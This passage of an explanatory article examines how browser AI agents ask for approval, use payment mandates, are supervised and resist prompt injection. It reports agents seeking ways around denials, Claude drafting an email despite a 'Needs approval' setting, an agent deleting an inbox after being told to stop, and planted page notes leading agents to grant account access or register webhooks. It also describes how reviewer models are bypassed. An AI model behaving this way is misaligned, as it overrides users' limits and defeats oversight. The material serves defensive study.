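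OpenAI separates permission for a site from permission for an action more clearly than its rivals do. Allowing the agent to use the rail site doesn't authorise it to buy anything there. OpenAI also promises that the agent will ask again before sending sensitive data, even if the user has already approved the site or the task. The request, which would have helped Robb, explains what the agent will send, to whom and why.

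Anthropic's written rules are not entirely consistent. Its permissions guide allows Claude to enter potentially sensitive information with the user's approval, while its safety page lists "inputting sensitive data" among the things Claude is prohibited from doing. The two could be reconciled if the ban covers only card and identity numbers, but users shouldn't have to work that out. The guide also lists actions that need explicit permission in every mode, which contradicts its description of "Skip all approvals".

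These rules can also change within months, and not always towards more freedom. eWeek's *Claude-for-Chrome Pilot* described an early version that could make purchases after confirmation but couldn't visit financial sites. Anthropic has since banned purchases and allowed financial sites with permission. OpenAI loosened its rules. An earlier version of its cloud browser page told users to keep to public sites that required no sign-in or payment, but Notebookcheck later reported that the browser had begun to accept logins.

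The companies also differ in how reliably they can keep their promises. In Chrome, a deterministic check against a list of sensitive sites triggers a request for approval before the agent opens a bank's website. For purchases and messages, Parker promises only that the agent "will try to pause", probably because recognising such actions often requires a model.

### When a question is worth the interruption

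Each confirmation costs the user some attention, so an agent shouldn't ask about everything. A simple rule weighs that cost against the loss the question could prevent. It uses four quantities:

- p is the chance that the action is unwanted.
- L is the part of the loss that the user can't undo.
- d is the chance that the user would notice the error when asked.
- c is the cost of the interruption.

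If the agent acts without asking, the expected loss is p × L. If it asks, the user catches a share d of the errors, which leaves an expected loss of (1 − d) × p × L, plus the cost c of answering. Asking is cheaper when the loss it prevents is greater than the interruption:

d × p × L > c

Suppose an agent is about to buy a non-refundable €120 ticket. There is a 3% chance that it's the wrong one, and the traveller would notice the error 80% of the time if asked to approve the purchase. Asking takes about a minute and a half of the traveller's time, which costs €0.50 at €20 an hour. It prevents an expected loss of 0.8 × 0.03 × €120 = €2.88, nearly six times the cost, so the agent should ask.

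If the ticket is refundable and a mistake would cost only a €5 fee, the same calculation gives 0.8 × 0.03 × €5 = €0.12, so the agent should buy it without asking for approval.

These figures are illustrative. With the same p, d and c, asking is worthwhile once about €21 is at stake. For the €120 ticket, asking is worthwhile unless the agent makes fewer than about one mistake in 190 purchases. Agents that make fewer mistakes should therefore ask less often, at least when little is at stake.

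d depends heavily on what the prompt displays. If the prompt shows only the payee and the amount, as a bank's approval request does, d is close to zero for a booking on the wrong Thursday. Adding the travel date might raise d to 0.8 with no extra effort. d will fall again if the agent asks for approval so often that people stop reading the prompts.

Under the rule, asking once is also better than asking many times. Asking before each of 40 clicks would cost €20 in interruptions, while a single question at the end is worth €2.88. The best time to ask is just before the agent commits, when the train, the total and the refund terms are final.

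The model is a poor choice for estimating p by itself. An agent that has confidently picked the wrong conference will estimate a tiny chance of error, so it may not ask the traveller when it most needs to. Providers can do better by measuring error rates for each kind of action over many tasks and using them to set the threshold in advance.

Even with good numbers, an average understates how much rare disasters matter. Suppose an action has a 1 in 100,000 chance of losing €20,000. Asking the user first is worth 0.8 × 0.00001 × €20,000 = €0.16, so the agent wouldn't ask. Many people would still want it to, because losing €20,000 once would hurt them far more than losing €1 on 20,000 occasions. Also, no provider can reliably measure such a small probability.

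The rule also applies to each action separately, so an agent could make twenty purchases of €20 each without asking for approval. A limit on total spending would prevent this.

The rule's most serious omission is harm to other people. Robb lost CA$5 when Muse sold his CA$15 keyboard for CA$10. Even if there was a 10% chance that he didn't want the deal, asking him would have been worth only CA$0.40. With an interruption costing CA$0.50, Muse was right not to ask under the rule. But this calculation leaves out the buyer's half-hour drive and the disclosure of Robb's address. A provider could try to add these to L, but putting a dollar figure on a stranger's wasted evening or a leaked medical record is mostly guesswork.

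The expected-loss calculation works best for ordinary purchases, within fixed limits. The agent should always ask before it makes a commitment to another person or gives private data to a new recipient, however small the expected loss. It should refuse to transfer the user's savings even if the estimated risk is tiny.

### How often agents actually pause

Requiring an agent to ask for approval works only if the agent follows the rule. Since January 2025, OpenAI has published tests that measure both whether the agent asks when it should and whether its tasks end badly.

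OpenAI first tested Operator's model without safeguards on 100 requests like those it expected from users. The model made 13 errors that caused some nuisance. A user could have reversed eight of them within minutes. The other five were harder to undo or possibly severe, and included an email to the wrong recipient, the wrong food order and a medication reminder with the wrong date. That is about one such error in every 20 tasks, not far from the illustrative 3%, though the model was early and the sample small.

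OpenAI trained Operator's model to ask for confirmation before it finalised actions with outside effects. On 607 tasks in 20 risk categories, it asked in 92% of the cases that needed a confirmation. OpenAI estimated that confirmations cut the risk from mistakes by about 90%. Operator also refused 94% of a set of high-risk tasks it was supposed to decline, such as banking transactions.

Recall measures how often an agent asks for approval when it should, but not how many unnecessary questions users have to answer. An agent that asked before every click would therefore score 100%.

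When OpenAI moved Operator to its o3 model in May 2025, recall rose to 94%, and the agent asked before every financial transaction in the test. Two months later, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reported 91% recall for Operator's successor, which OpenAI considered an underestimate because the test had wrongly counted many cases as failures. The successor paused before 100% of financial transactions and changes to permissions, and before 99.9% of high-stakes messages. It was less reliable at refusing high-stakes financial tasks such as account transfers, declining 89% of them, compared with 98% for Operator on o3.

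By April 2026, confirmation scores were close to perfect in obvious cases. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports scores of 1.00 for financial transactions, 0.98 for high-stakes communication and 0.94 for confirmations in general. The general score had not improved since GPT-5.2. If an errand has three ordinary steps that each need confirmation, and misses are independent, an agent with a score of 0.94 would ask at all three steps only about 83% of the time.

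These scores also depend on a written policy that accompanies the model. In ChatGPT, OpenAI supplies that policy and can correct it quickly. Developers who build their own agents on the model can change when those agents need the user's approval, so a shopping app running on GPT-5.5 may stop for approval less often than ChatGPT does.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports a harder test, in which OpenAI gave its models realistic browsing and office tasks with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking items and complicated permissions, and counted unwanted outcomes. Every task could be completed safely. OpenAI ran the models with and without the confirmation policy, which users get by default.

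| Unwanted outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any kind | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data sent where it shouldn't go | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised message | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |

The policy prevented about four in five of the older model's unauthorised transactions. It helped Astra much less, because Astra made far fewer mistakes to begin with. It did not reduce Astra's data leaks.

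The 4.3% doesn't contradict GPT-5.5's perfect score for financial transactions, because the two tests measure different things. A model can reliably ask before an obvious payment and still fail to recognise an unusual step as a payment, or treat an ambiguous instruction as approval. OpenAI designed the tasks to provoke such errors, so an ordinary train booking should go wrong much less often. But real sites have confusing buttons too, so a perfect recall score doesn't guarantee that the model will ask before every payment.

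Comparisons between companies are rarer. When OpenAI announced Astra, it reported that Astra had 74.7% fewer unintended outcomes than Claude Fable 5.1 in a test of this kind. OpenAI was testing a competitor's model, and the result is weak evidence about Claude in Chrome, where Anthropic adds its own checks and bans.

In January 2026, Captain wrote in *Chrome’s New AI Can Shop and Log In for You* that auto browse "won't complete a purchase on its own". Google's help page now acknowledges that Gemini might mistakenly complete a purchase without permission. It also mentions the opposite error, in which Gemini asks the user to take over a step it could normally do.

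An agent also has to accept a refusal, because working around one can undo the benefit of asking for approval. In another test for the Astra system card, OpenAI started models at the point where a system had just denied them access or shown a warning. GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way around the barrier in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. Most of the situations were low-stakes, and OpenAI had switched off outside controls that might have stopped the attempts.

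### Approving a purchase in advance

A prompt at checkout only works if the user is there to answer it. If the traveller is on a plane when the fare drops to €95, the agent waits and the fare may disappear. With a payment mandate, the user gives approval at the beginning by signing a digital statement of what the agent may buy. The companies handling the payment can then check the purchase against that statement.

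Google announced a public design for this, the Agent Payments Protocol or AP2, in September 2025 with more than 60 partners, including Mastercard, American Express and PayPal. The original version has three signed documents:

- An intent mandate records what the user wants when they won't be present at checkout. It can include the type of product, the price limit, the permitted payment methods and an expiry time, along with the agent's own restatement of the request for the user to check.
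- A cart mandate fixes one particular purchase. The seller signs the exact items and price, which commits it to supplying them, and a user who is present then signs as well.
- A payment mandate tells the card network and the bank that an AI agent was involved and whether the user was present.

To buy the train ticket, the traveller would sign an intent mandate on their phone before leaving for the airport: one adult ticket from Brussels to Frankfurt on 14 January, no more than €120, valid until 8 pm. The agent would search as usual. When it found a suitable train, the rail company would return a signed basket with the date, the fare and the seat reservation. Ordinary software could compare the total with the limit and reject a €124 ticket, whatever the model had concluded. If the basket gave the date in a standard field, the software could also reject a ticket for the wrong Thursday.

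Such checks work only if software can read the basket reliably. Google's Universal Commerce Protocol, which major retailers and payment companies support, could make this possible. Captain describes it as a standard way for agents to deal with product listings, baskets and checkouts.

In April 2025, Mastercard announced Agent Pay and Visa announced Intelligent Commerce. Both replace the card number with a token, a substitute number that works only under set conditions. The card network can tie the token to one agent and to limits the cardholder has approved, so a thief who copied it from a web page would find it hard to use elsewhere. The token resembles a virtual card with a spending cap, but the bank can also see that an agent is making the purchase.

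A payment token works well for enforcing an amount, a seller and a deadline, because a payment request normally contains these details. It would still allow a purchase for the wrong Thursday unless the seller also passed on the contents of the basket.

A mandate interrupts the user once, at a time they choose and before any seller's page can influence the agent. It also lowers p in the rule for asking, for every error that the signed terms can express. The signatures are better evidence in a dispute than a chat history. For example, a traveller charged €124 could show the bank a signed limit of €120.

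But a mandate doesn't protect the user from mistakes in its terms. If the traveller signs for 7 January by mistake, every check will pass and the agent will buy the wrong ticket. Vague terms are also a problem, because software can enforce "no more than €120" but needs a model to interpret "a convenient train". For expensive or unusual purchases, it is still worth asking the user to check the basket before payment if they are available.

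A mandate also doesn't restrict an agent that can pay another way. If the rail account has a saved card and the agent can press "Buy now", it can use the ordinary checkout, where nobody compares the order with the signed terms. To make the mandate binding, the traveller would have to remove the saved card or block that button. Even then, the mandate would cover only the payment. If the agent joins the loyalty scheme on the way to the checkout, it will have shared the traveller's name and address before any payment check begins.

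## Can a user supervise the agent without approving everything blindly?

A payment mandate covers only the payment, so someone still has to supervise the rest of the errand. The traveller could watch the browser while the agent works, approve each step, approve a plan at the start, wait for the agent to call when it needs something, or read a log afterwards. Watching takes as long as booking, which removes most of the reason for having an agent. The traveller can read a log in a minute, but only after the agent has spent the money.

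### Five roles for the user

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) sorts agents by the role they leave to the user. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts the same five roles and traces the idea of such scales to an earlier ten-level one for the remote control of undersea equipment. Here is how the roles apply to the train.

| Level and role | What the traveller does | How the traveller can step in |
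|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | Plans the trip and leads the browsing; the agent helps on request and acts only with approval | Full control throughout |
| 2. Collaborator | Edits the agent's plan and does some steps in person, such as choosing the train | Takes over the browser at any time |
| 3. Consultant | Comments on the plan and answers questions about preferences | Pauses the agent and requests changes, perhaps without being able to take over |
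| 4. Approver | Supplies a password or approves the purchase when the agent stops | Approves or refuses |
| 5. Observer | Follows an activity log | Has only an emergency off-switch |

Approving every step belongs to level 1, approving a plan to level 3, and waiting for the agent to call on the user to level 4. Watching live could belong to more than one level, because a traveller who can take the mouse at any moment is a collaborator, while one who has only a stop button is an observer, however closely they watch.

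Feng and colleagues treat an agent's level of autonomy as a design choice, separate from how capable the agent is. A provider can make a very capable agent consult its user before each action, or let a weak one run alone on a simple task. To find a suitable level, they suggest running the agent without help, then adding approvals, then advice, until it completes enough of its tasks. This would show how much help the agent needs to complete its tasks, but not how much harm it does while working on them.

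One errand can also use several levels. The traveller might be an observer while the agent compares fares, an approver at the payment page and an operator for the password. This makes better use of the traveller's time than a single level for the whole booking, provided the agent recognises when to switch. Feng and colleagues list recognising when to switch as an open problem for level 4, along with "rubber stamping", in which users who have stopped paying attention approve whatever appears. They also warn that an agent whose aims conflict with its user's could exploit rubber stamping to gain more freedom.

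### What 21 proposals and five products offer

Most agents already give users some control. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) examined 21 agent systems in commercial use. In 16 of them, users could configure what the agent was allowed to access, in 15 they could approve actions as they came up, and in 14 they could write rules in advance.

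*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) examines how such controls work, focusing on permissions that each user can set rather than one policy for everybody. A single policy might, for example, block passport details from going to any site except recognised airlines. That rule would frustrate a customer of a small travel agency and wouldn't satisfy someone who never wants an agent to share a passport number.

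They reviewed 21 proposed systems from 2024 to 2026, nearly all from research papers. For each one they recorded how users state their wishes, how the system turns those wishes into an internal rule, and how it enforces the rule. The proposals had three main aims:

- Twelve tried to keep the user's effort low. Some let people write rules in ordinary language, and others predicted the rules from the request.
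- Eleven used formal specifications, meaning rules in a precise notation. One approach labels data as private or public and restricts where each kind may go.
- Twelve enforced the rules deterministically, either with ordinary code or by putting the decision to the user.

None of the 21 systems fully achieved all three. Of the twelve low-effort systems, five also had deterministic enforcement and two had formal specifications, but none of them had both. No one had proved that the enforcement code was correct.

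Michael and Roesner think a system with all three is achievable, since several proposals already combine two. Combining all three may be harder than that suggests, because a formal rule needs exact terms. Either the user works them out or an AI model guesses them, and if the model guesses wrong, fixed code will reliably enforce the wrong rule.

Michael and Roesner also tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026: the Claude chatbot, Claude Cowork, ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode, ChatGPT's agent mode and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. They set up each one with a new account or a clean environment, granted it a few permissions, gave it tasks such as drafting and sending an email, and then tried to revoke the permissions.

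The products tended either to prompt users frequently or to rely on review by an AI model that users could barely see or control. ChatGPT's chat mode required approval for every action that a permission covered, and Michael and Roesner found no way to approve anything in advance. In the Claude chatbot, they set the creation of email drafts to "Needs approval", but Claude created a draft without asking. According to the browser's log, the software had marked the action as needing no approval, and Claude explained that it had inferred permission from the request. The researchers reproduced this at least three times and reported it to Anthropic in July.

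An unsent draft does little harm, and a user who asked for one probably wouldn't want a prompt about it. But the setting misrepresented who was deciding. The only alternatives were "Always allow" and "Blocked", so a user who wanted to decide each time could not. Codex's automatic review was more transparent because it was off by default and had its own switch, although that switch applied to every tool in the session.

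ChatGPT's agent mode, the only browsing agent of the five, offered no permission settings for its remote browser. It opened Gmail there without asking, although ChatGPT required permission for Gmail in its chat mode. The cloud browser that has since replaced agent mode asks about new sites. These products change quickly, and because their code is closed, Michael and Roesner could judge them only from the outside.

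### How attention runs out

Even an accurate permission prompt fails if the user doesn't read it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of the company's coding agent accepted 93% of its permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the share at 97% in August.

Most of the commands were probably safe and deserved approval, so such figures don't prove carelessness. A better test is whether people refuse a bad command. Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers, through a research vendor, to join a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the study replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers refused about 17% of such commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's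 automatic reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands, regardless of session length.

Anthropic published these results to explain why it was replacing prompts with that reviewer, and the testers were not risking their own code. Still, the decline within a session is hard to explain except by fatigue or habit.

A browsing agent should be easier to supervise than a coding agent. Many people can't tell what a shell command does, but most people can understand "Buy one ticket from Brussels to Frankfurt for €118". A browsing agent that confirms only important actions also asks for approval a few times per errand rather than fifty times.

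*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested supervision in a setting closer to browsing. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions involving email, a trip to the airport and some tidying up afterwards. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had requested, such as adding $12 travel insurance or reading recent bank transactions. Participants who had to approve every action blocked about 60% of the unrequested actions and allowed 94% of those the errands required.

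That is far better than the coding testers managed, though the two figures don't measure quite the same thing. Some participants may have wanted the insurance, and 88% of this group allowed an unrequested call to the airport to confirm the flight. We also can't learn much from eighteen prompts in one sitting about how people would respond after months of using an agent. The result suggests that people can judge everyday actions described in plain language while the prompts are still new to them.

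The rule for asking shows what inattention costs. The prompt before the €120 purchase was worth €2.88 and cost €0.50 of the traveller's time. If the chance of noticing an error falls to 0.1, and the chance of a wrong ticket stays at 3%, the calculation becomes

0.1 × 0.03 × €120 = €0.36

which is less than €0.50, so the prompt no longer pays. The break-even point is a chance of about 0.14. A traveller as attentive as Anthropic's testers early in a session would be just above it, and after 50 prompts well below it.

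Someone who approves without reading spends less than €0.50 worth of time, since five seconds are worth about €0.03. On that basis, even a barely noticed prompt seems worth showing, so a provider that counts only the seconds each question takes will ask far too many. Unnecessary prompts also make users less likely to notice the important ones. If a string of questions about cookie banners and seat maps lowers the chance of noticing from 0.8 to 0.1, the prompt about the ticket loses €2.52 of its value.

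### Letting software answer

Anthropic's remedy is to leave most approvals to a reviewer model. On 22 October 2026 it announced that this would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decisions. If it blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, a person takes over.

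In an earlier test on 52 real cases in which Claude Code had overstepped, the reviewer missed 17%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. One user had said "Clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes), and the reviewer treated this as consent to overwrite the project's shared history. A reviewer could make the same mistake with "sort out my trains" and let the agent cancel the trip to Paris. Anthropic says automatic review may be a step backwards for people who read every prompt carefully.

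A good reviewer also doesn't help much if the user approves the actions it flags. In one of Yan's groups, a model sorted the actions in advance and passed all seven excessive ones to the participants, who approved 46% of them.

A second remedy is to predict the user's answer. Wu, Yang and colleagues, in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, asked 205 people which personal data an assistant could share in situations involving health, finance, entertainment and other subjects. They then built a model that predicts a person's decisions from their earlier choices and those of similar people.

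Its predictions were right 85.1% of the time overall, and 94.4% of the time when it was highly confident. Without any history of the user, it was right 66.9% of the time, and a history of one to four requests improved accuracy by 10.8%. A browsing agent could therefore learn fairly quickly that its user gives rail companies a date of birth but not a phone number.

An accuracy of 85.1% means about one wrong decision in seven. When the less certain cases are left to the user, accuracy on the rest is 94.4%, or about one wrong decision in 18. Wu and colleagues predicted only decisions about sharing data, so their results don't show whether a model could predict consent to a purchase. The method also learns to repeat people's mistakes, and participants often granted too much or too little. A model trained on Matt Robb's "Allow Always" for Muse would have predicted that he didn't mind strangers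 having his address.

Hiding personal data from the agent spares the user many of these decisions. *PrivWeb* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes an add-on that uses a small AI model on the user's computer to look for personal information on each page. The add-on removes what it finds before the page reaches the agent and briefly highlights the removed items for the user. Names, addresses and health details stay hidden unless the user releases them. For financial information, identity numbers, online identities and email addresses, the add-on pauses the agent until the user allows or denies access.

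The local model had an average detection accuracy of 75.4% on recordings of 100 web tasks containing 2,189 pieces of personal information. It scored 100% for addresses, health information and financial information, but only 72.5% for identity numbers and 71.1% for online identities, two of the four kinds that are supposed to trigger a pause. It took 6.42 seconds per page, which would add about two minutes to an average task of 19 steps if the agent loaded a new page at every step.

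In Zhang and colleagues' laboratory study with 14 people, PrivWeb lowered participants' perceived privacy risk without requiring extra mental effort. Feeling safe matters, but a tool that misses a quarter of the data could also make people feel safer than they are. PrivWeb's default is still better than showing the agent everything. The way it decides when to pause works less well for the train booking, because almost every booking form asks for an email address. If the mandate already listed the email address, the agent could enter it without pausing.

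Some permission questions need a person to answer them. *Janus* (Brigham, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an email requesting the details of a family reunion. The sender may be a relative or a stranger, and perhaps only the user can tell. The study compared six designs for handling permissions in three scenarios, with three simulated users answering the prompts. User input could greatly improve privacy and security, and help from AI could reduce the user's mental effort, but no design was best in every case. Simulated users let researchers compare many designs cheaply, but real people may tire in ways the simulation doesn't reproduce.

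### Plans and standing rules

People seem to read plans more critically than permission requests. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of its individual permission requests. Part of the gap may be because plans are more often poor. But a plan also arrives once, before the work starts, and describes a result that the user can judge.

For the train, the plan might be: "Find trains that reach Frankfurt by noon on 14 January, choose the cheapest with a total under €120, and buy a non-refundable ticket with your saved card." The traveller can check the date, the price limit and the refund terms in a few seconds.

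But the agent writes the plan before it has seen the fares. If every suitable train costs more than €120, it needs a new plan, and the traveller's approval of the old one shouldn't carry over. A plan only states what the agent intends to do unless the permission system also sets boundaries. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), based on interviews and a survey of software practitioners, recommends that permission systems keep those boundaries in place when an agent changes its plan.

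Standing rules let one decision cover many errands, which ought to reduce prompts and protect people from approving things in a hurry. Yan's study tested this with its third group. Before the simulated day began, the group's 35 members chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and accessing private information.

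The rules made protection worse. After statistical adjustment, the share of excessive actions blocked was 20 percentage points lower among participants who wrote rules than among those who approved each action individually. Participants who wrote rules saw about 11 prompts instead of 18, but their total supervision time, including writing the rules, was not reliably shorter. All three groups reported feeling similarly in control.

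The main reason is that 114 of the 140 rules were "ask", which only postpones the decision. Participants who had written rules then approved 67% of the excessive actions, compared with 40% in the group without rules. Yan couldn't establish why. Perhaps people felt they had already dealt with the risk by choosing "ask". The study was a simulation with nothing at stake. Yan also recruited some of the rule-writing group later than the rest, but the gap was slightly larger among the participants from the original random assignment.

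Choosing "ask" was often reasonable because the categories were too broad to decide much in advance. A rule of "never spend money" would have blocked the airport ride that the user wanted, and "always allow" would have let the agent buy the insurance. Private information was an exception. In this simulated day, "never" would have blocked only excessive actions, but just 10 of the 35 chose it.

People also write permission rules that are too broad. By June 2026, almost half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created a rule allowing shell commands, and nearly all of those rules permitted practically any command. Anthropic now ignores these broad rules while automatic review is on, but keeps the narrow ones.

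A narrower rule names a recipient, an amount or a purpose. "Always allow seat reservations up to €6 with this rail company" would let the agent reserve seats without asking each time, but not buy travel insurance. Few people will write such a rule unprompted, so Yan suggests that the software look for patterns in repeated approvals and propose a narrow rule for the user to confirm. For actions that the user can reverse, Yan suggests a short countdown during which the user can cancel, with an undo button afterwards. The study tested neither idea. A countdown would suit filling a basket, but not buying a non-refundable ticket, because a traveller who was away from the screen could not cancel in time.

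Expiry has less evidence behind it, mostly from incidents such as the Muse sale. Each expired permission also means another prompt later, so a permission that lapses every hour would add to the fatigue it was meant to relieve. Letting a permission lapse when the ticket arrives adds almost no prompts, since the next trip needs a new date and a new cap anyway.

### Stopping, checking and revoking

Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports on an Anthropic study of millions of interactions, in which experienced users let the agent work longer without approving each step but interrupted it more often when something looked wrong. This could be a good use of attention, but someone has to be watching, which is easier for a developer at a screen than for a traveller at lunch.

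Supervision also requires a reliable way to stop the agent. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway and continued after she told it to stop. A stop request typed into the chat is just another input to the model, so it may not stop the agent. A stop button should make the browser refuse all further clicks from the agent, whatever the model outputs.

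Stopping the agent doesn't cancel an order it has already sent. If the traveller presses the stop button while the payment page is loading, the rail company may already have charged the card, and the traveller needs a record to find out. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, users cared whether they could undo an action and work out afterwards what had happened.

A log that the agent writes at the end of the task may be incomplete, or may describe what the agent meant to do rather than what it did. *Janus* (2026), a logging system unrelated to the permission study of the same name, saves its record before an action takes effect. If the software crashes during payment, the record of the attempt survives, and the agent has a reason to check whether the purchase went through before buying another ticket. The system also ties each approval to the exact proposal the user saw, so approval of a €118 ticket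 wouldn't carry over if the price rose to €124. Anyone with the log and a public key can check later that the record is genuine.

The tests of this system used loan approvals. When the instructions left out the lending limit, the AI model approved up to six loans beyond its mandate, and a fixed check refused all six. But the check relied on the amount the model declared, so it let through several loans whose declared amount was too low. A genuine log can therefore contain a false figure. For the train, the log should record the date and total from the rail company's page or signed basket, not from the agent's summary.

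A log of this kind helps the traveller catch a mistake while it can still be fixed. Someone who reads "Thursday 7 January" an hour after the purchase may still be able to cancel or exchange the ticket, but it is too late if they only notice the date on the platform.

Users should be able to revoke a permission as easily as they grant it, but often they can't. Of the 21 proposals that Michael and Roesner reviewed, only six clearly let users change or revoke a permission later, and two of those allowed it only between sessions. Commercial agents generally did better, with exceptions. The researchers found no way within Claude Cowork to withdraw access to a folder once it had been granted. A new session started without the permission, but an old session kept it and could use it again if the user reopened that session. They also describe a survey of 18 web agents by Yi Evie Zhang and Ge Wang,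 which found missing or misleading revocation options and permissions that applied more broadly than what the user had chosen on screen.

Overlapping permissions cause a failure that is harder to notice. Sharma and Grossman note that in AC4A, the system that can limit an agent to part of a calendar, removing one permission may change nothing if another still covers the same data. A traveller who had allowed the agent to read January, and separately to read 14 January, could delete the January permission and reasonably assume that the agent could now see only the conference date. If they deleted only the permission for the 14th, the agent could still read the whole month, including that day. A better settings page would show what the agent can still reach after each change.

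Until products do that, the traveller can use Michael and Roesner's test of revoking the permission and then repeating the request. After the ticket arrives, the traveller removes the rail site from the agent's permissions and asks it to open the booking. If the booking appears, the agent still has access.

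## What keeps the agent to its limits when a web page tells it otherwise?

Revoking access protects the rail account after the trip, but the agent needs that access during the booking, when it spends much of its time reading text that strangers wrote. Suppose it consults a travel guide before opening the rail site, and the guide contains a note that describes some unrelated approval as a routine step before booking. Under the traveller's mandate, the agent must not join or subscribe to anything. If it follows the note instead, something other than the agent has to stop it.

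### Why a written limit can fail

A language model receives the provider's rules, the traveller's request and the text of the guide as one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In guidance for developers of browser agents, Google (2026) explains that this leaves models open to indirect prompt injection. It adds that nobody can guarantee safety inside the model itself, because models are probabilistic.

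Ordinary software separates instructions from data more firmly than a language model does. If a passenger types "cancel all bookings" into the surname field of a well-built rail site, the site stores the text as a surname. A model has to infer from a sentence's wording and position whether it is an instruction, and an attacker can choose wording that misleads it.

The agent needs to follow some of the instructions on a web page, so telling it to ignore them all wouldn't work. If a page says "Choose a seat before continuing" and the agent disregards it, the booking may fail. An attack succeeds by making a new task look like a step in the original task.

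Developers can use a technique called spotlighting to help the model distinguish page text from instructions. A simple version puts special markers around the text, but an attacker who guesses the closing marker can make the text after it appear to be outside the marked section. A stronger version encodes the text in Base64, which makes it about a third longer. In both versions, the model has to read the content to use it, so the content can still mislead it.

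Providers therefore add limits outside the model. The four main places to enforce one compare as follows.

| Where the limit sits | What it sees | What it can stop | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training and instructions | The rules, the request and the page, in one stream | Any kind of action, including ones nobody listed | The model mistakes page text for part of its task |
| Reviewer model | The request and the proposed action; some reviewers also read incoming text | Actions that don't fit the request | It approves a harmful action that looks like part of the task |
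| Deterministic check in the browser | Addresses, types of command, outgoing data | Anything a fixed rule can describe | It allows harm within the permitted sites and commands |
| Check where the action completes | The exact request and, if the service has received them, the user's limits | Any request outside those limits | The limits are wrong, or the service has no such check |

### Training and instructions

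According to Parker, Google trains Gemini on known attacks and uses spotlighting to make it strongly favour the user's instructions over those on a page. This kind of defence covers every action the agent can take and needs no help from websites, but its reliability depends on the model recognising the attack.

In June 2026, Hossen tested agents with the model as the only barrier. The test websites ran on a local server, with each party's pages on a separate origin. The agents used the open-source Browser Use framework and two production models, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The server treated the agent's browser as a signed-in user's.

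In one scenario, the user asked only for a summary of a page about a billing export. The attack version of the page contained a two-sentence note that presented an access review as holding up the work. A link led to a consent screen, where an account holder can give an outside app access to an account. In the other scenario, the user asked the agent to complete any pending setup tasks in a guide. The note in this scenario supplied a webhook address, and the service would automatically send the account's billing events there. The user had delegated the setup but had not chosen where to send the data.

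Without a defence, the agents completed the unauthorised action in all 73 attack runs of the main evaluation, 53 of them approvals and 20 webhook registrations. When a harmless note replaced the planted one, no agent attempted the action in any of 92 runs. The planted notes never told the agent to disregard its task. In all 53 approvals, the consent screen displayed a code containing the word "privileged", and a version with a request to check the details before approving made no difference.

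Hossen then added an explicit policy to Haiku's prompt that only the user's task, not text on a page, could authorise access. Of 10 consent attacks, 7 still succeeded. On another version of the pages, where addresses and code labelled the parties' roles and the screen used standard consent wording, only 1 of 10 attacks succeeded under the same policy. Ten runs are too few for precise rates, and the 95% interval for the 7 successes is 35% to 93%. Still, the gap suggests that the policy worked mainly when the page supplied these cues, which a real attacker would leave out.

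The 73 out of 73 result is less general than it sounds because each scenario repeated one fixed note. On the labelled pages, a vaguer note in small print succeeded in 4 of 10 runs with Haiku and in none of 10 with GPT-5.4, an earlier OpenAI model. The agents also lacked the safeguards of products like Claude in Chrome. The experiment therefore provides little evidence of how often those products fail, but it shows that an attacker may not need much when the model is the only safeguard.

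### A second model that checks the action

A reviewer model can judge an action without having read the text that prompted it. In Chrome this is the job of the User Alignment Critic, a separate model built with Gemini. Parker describes a process that would work like this for the train:

1. The planner, Gemini's main model, reads the traveller's request and the current page and proposes an action.
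2. Before Chrome performs the action, the critic receives metadata about it, meaning a description of the action without the raw page content.
3. The critic decides whether the action serves the traveller's stated goal.
4. If it does, Chrome performs the action. If it doesn't, the critic vetoes it and gives the planner feedback for a new plan.
5. If the planner fails repeatedly, it can return control to the traveller.

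Google doesn't show the critic the web page, so text planted there can't reach it directly. A critic that read the same page as the planner might be misled by the same text. The critic therefore has less context, but its job is also simpler, since it only has to approve or reject.

If the planner proposed giving an outside app access to the rail account, the critic should veto it, because buying a ticket doesn't require that. A click on "Continue" is harder to judge, because it opens the seat map on one page and adds insurance on another. Parker doesn't specify what the metadata contains. A fuller description of each click would help the critic tell the two apart, but it would also give an attacker more room to influence the critic through what the planner writes.

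An attack can also stay within the user's goal. Suppose the user asks for a train under €120, and a fake review leads the planner to choose one for €119 when an equally good one costs €95. The purchase still matches the request, so the critic would have no obvious grounds to reject it.

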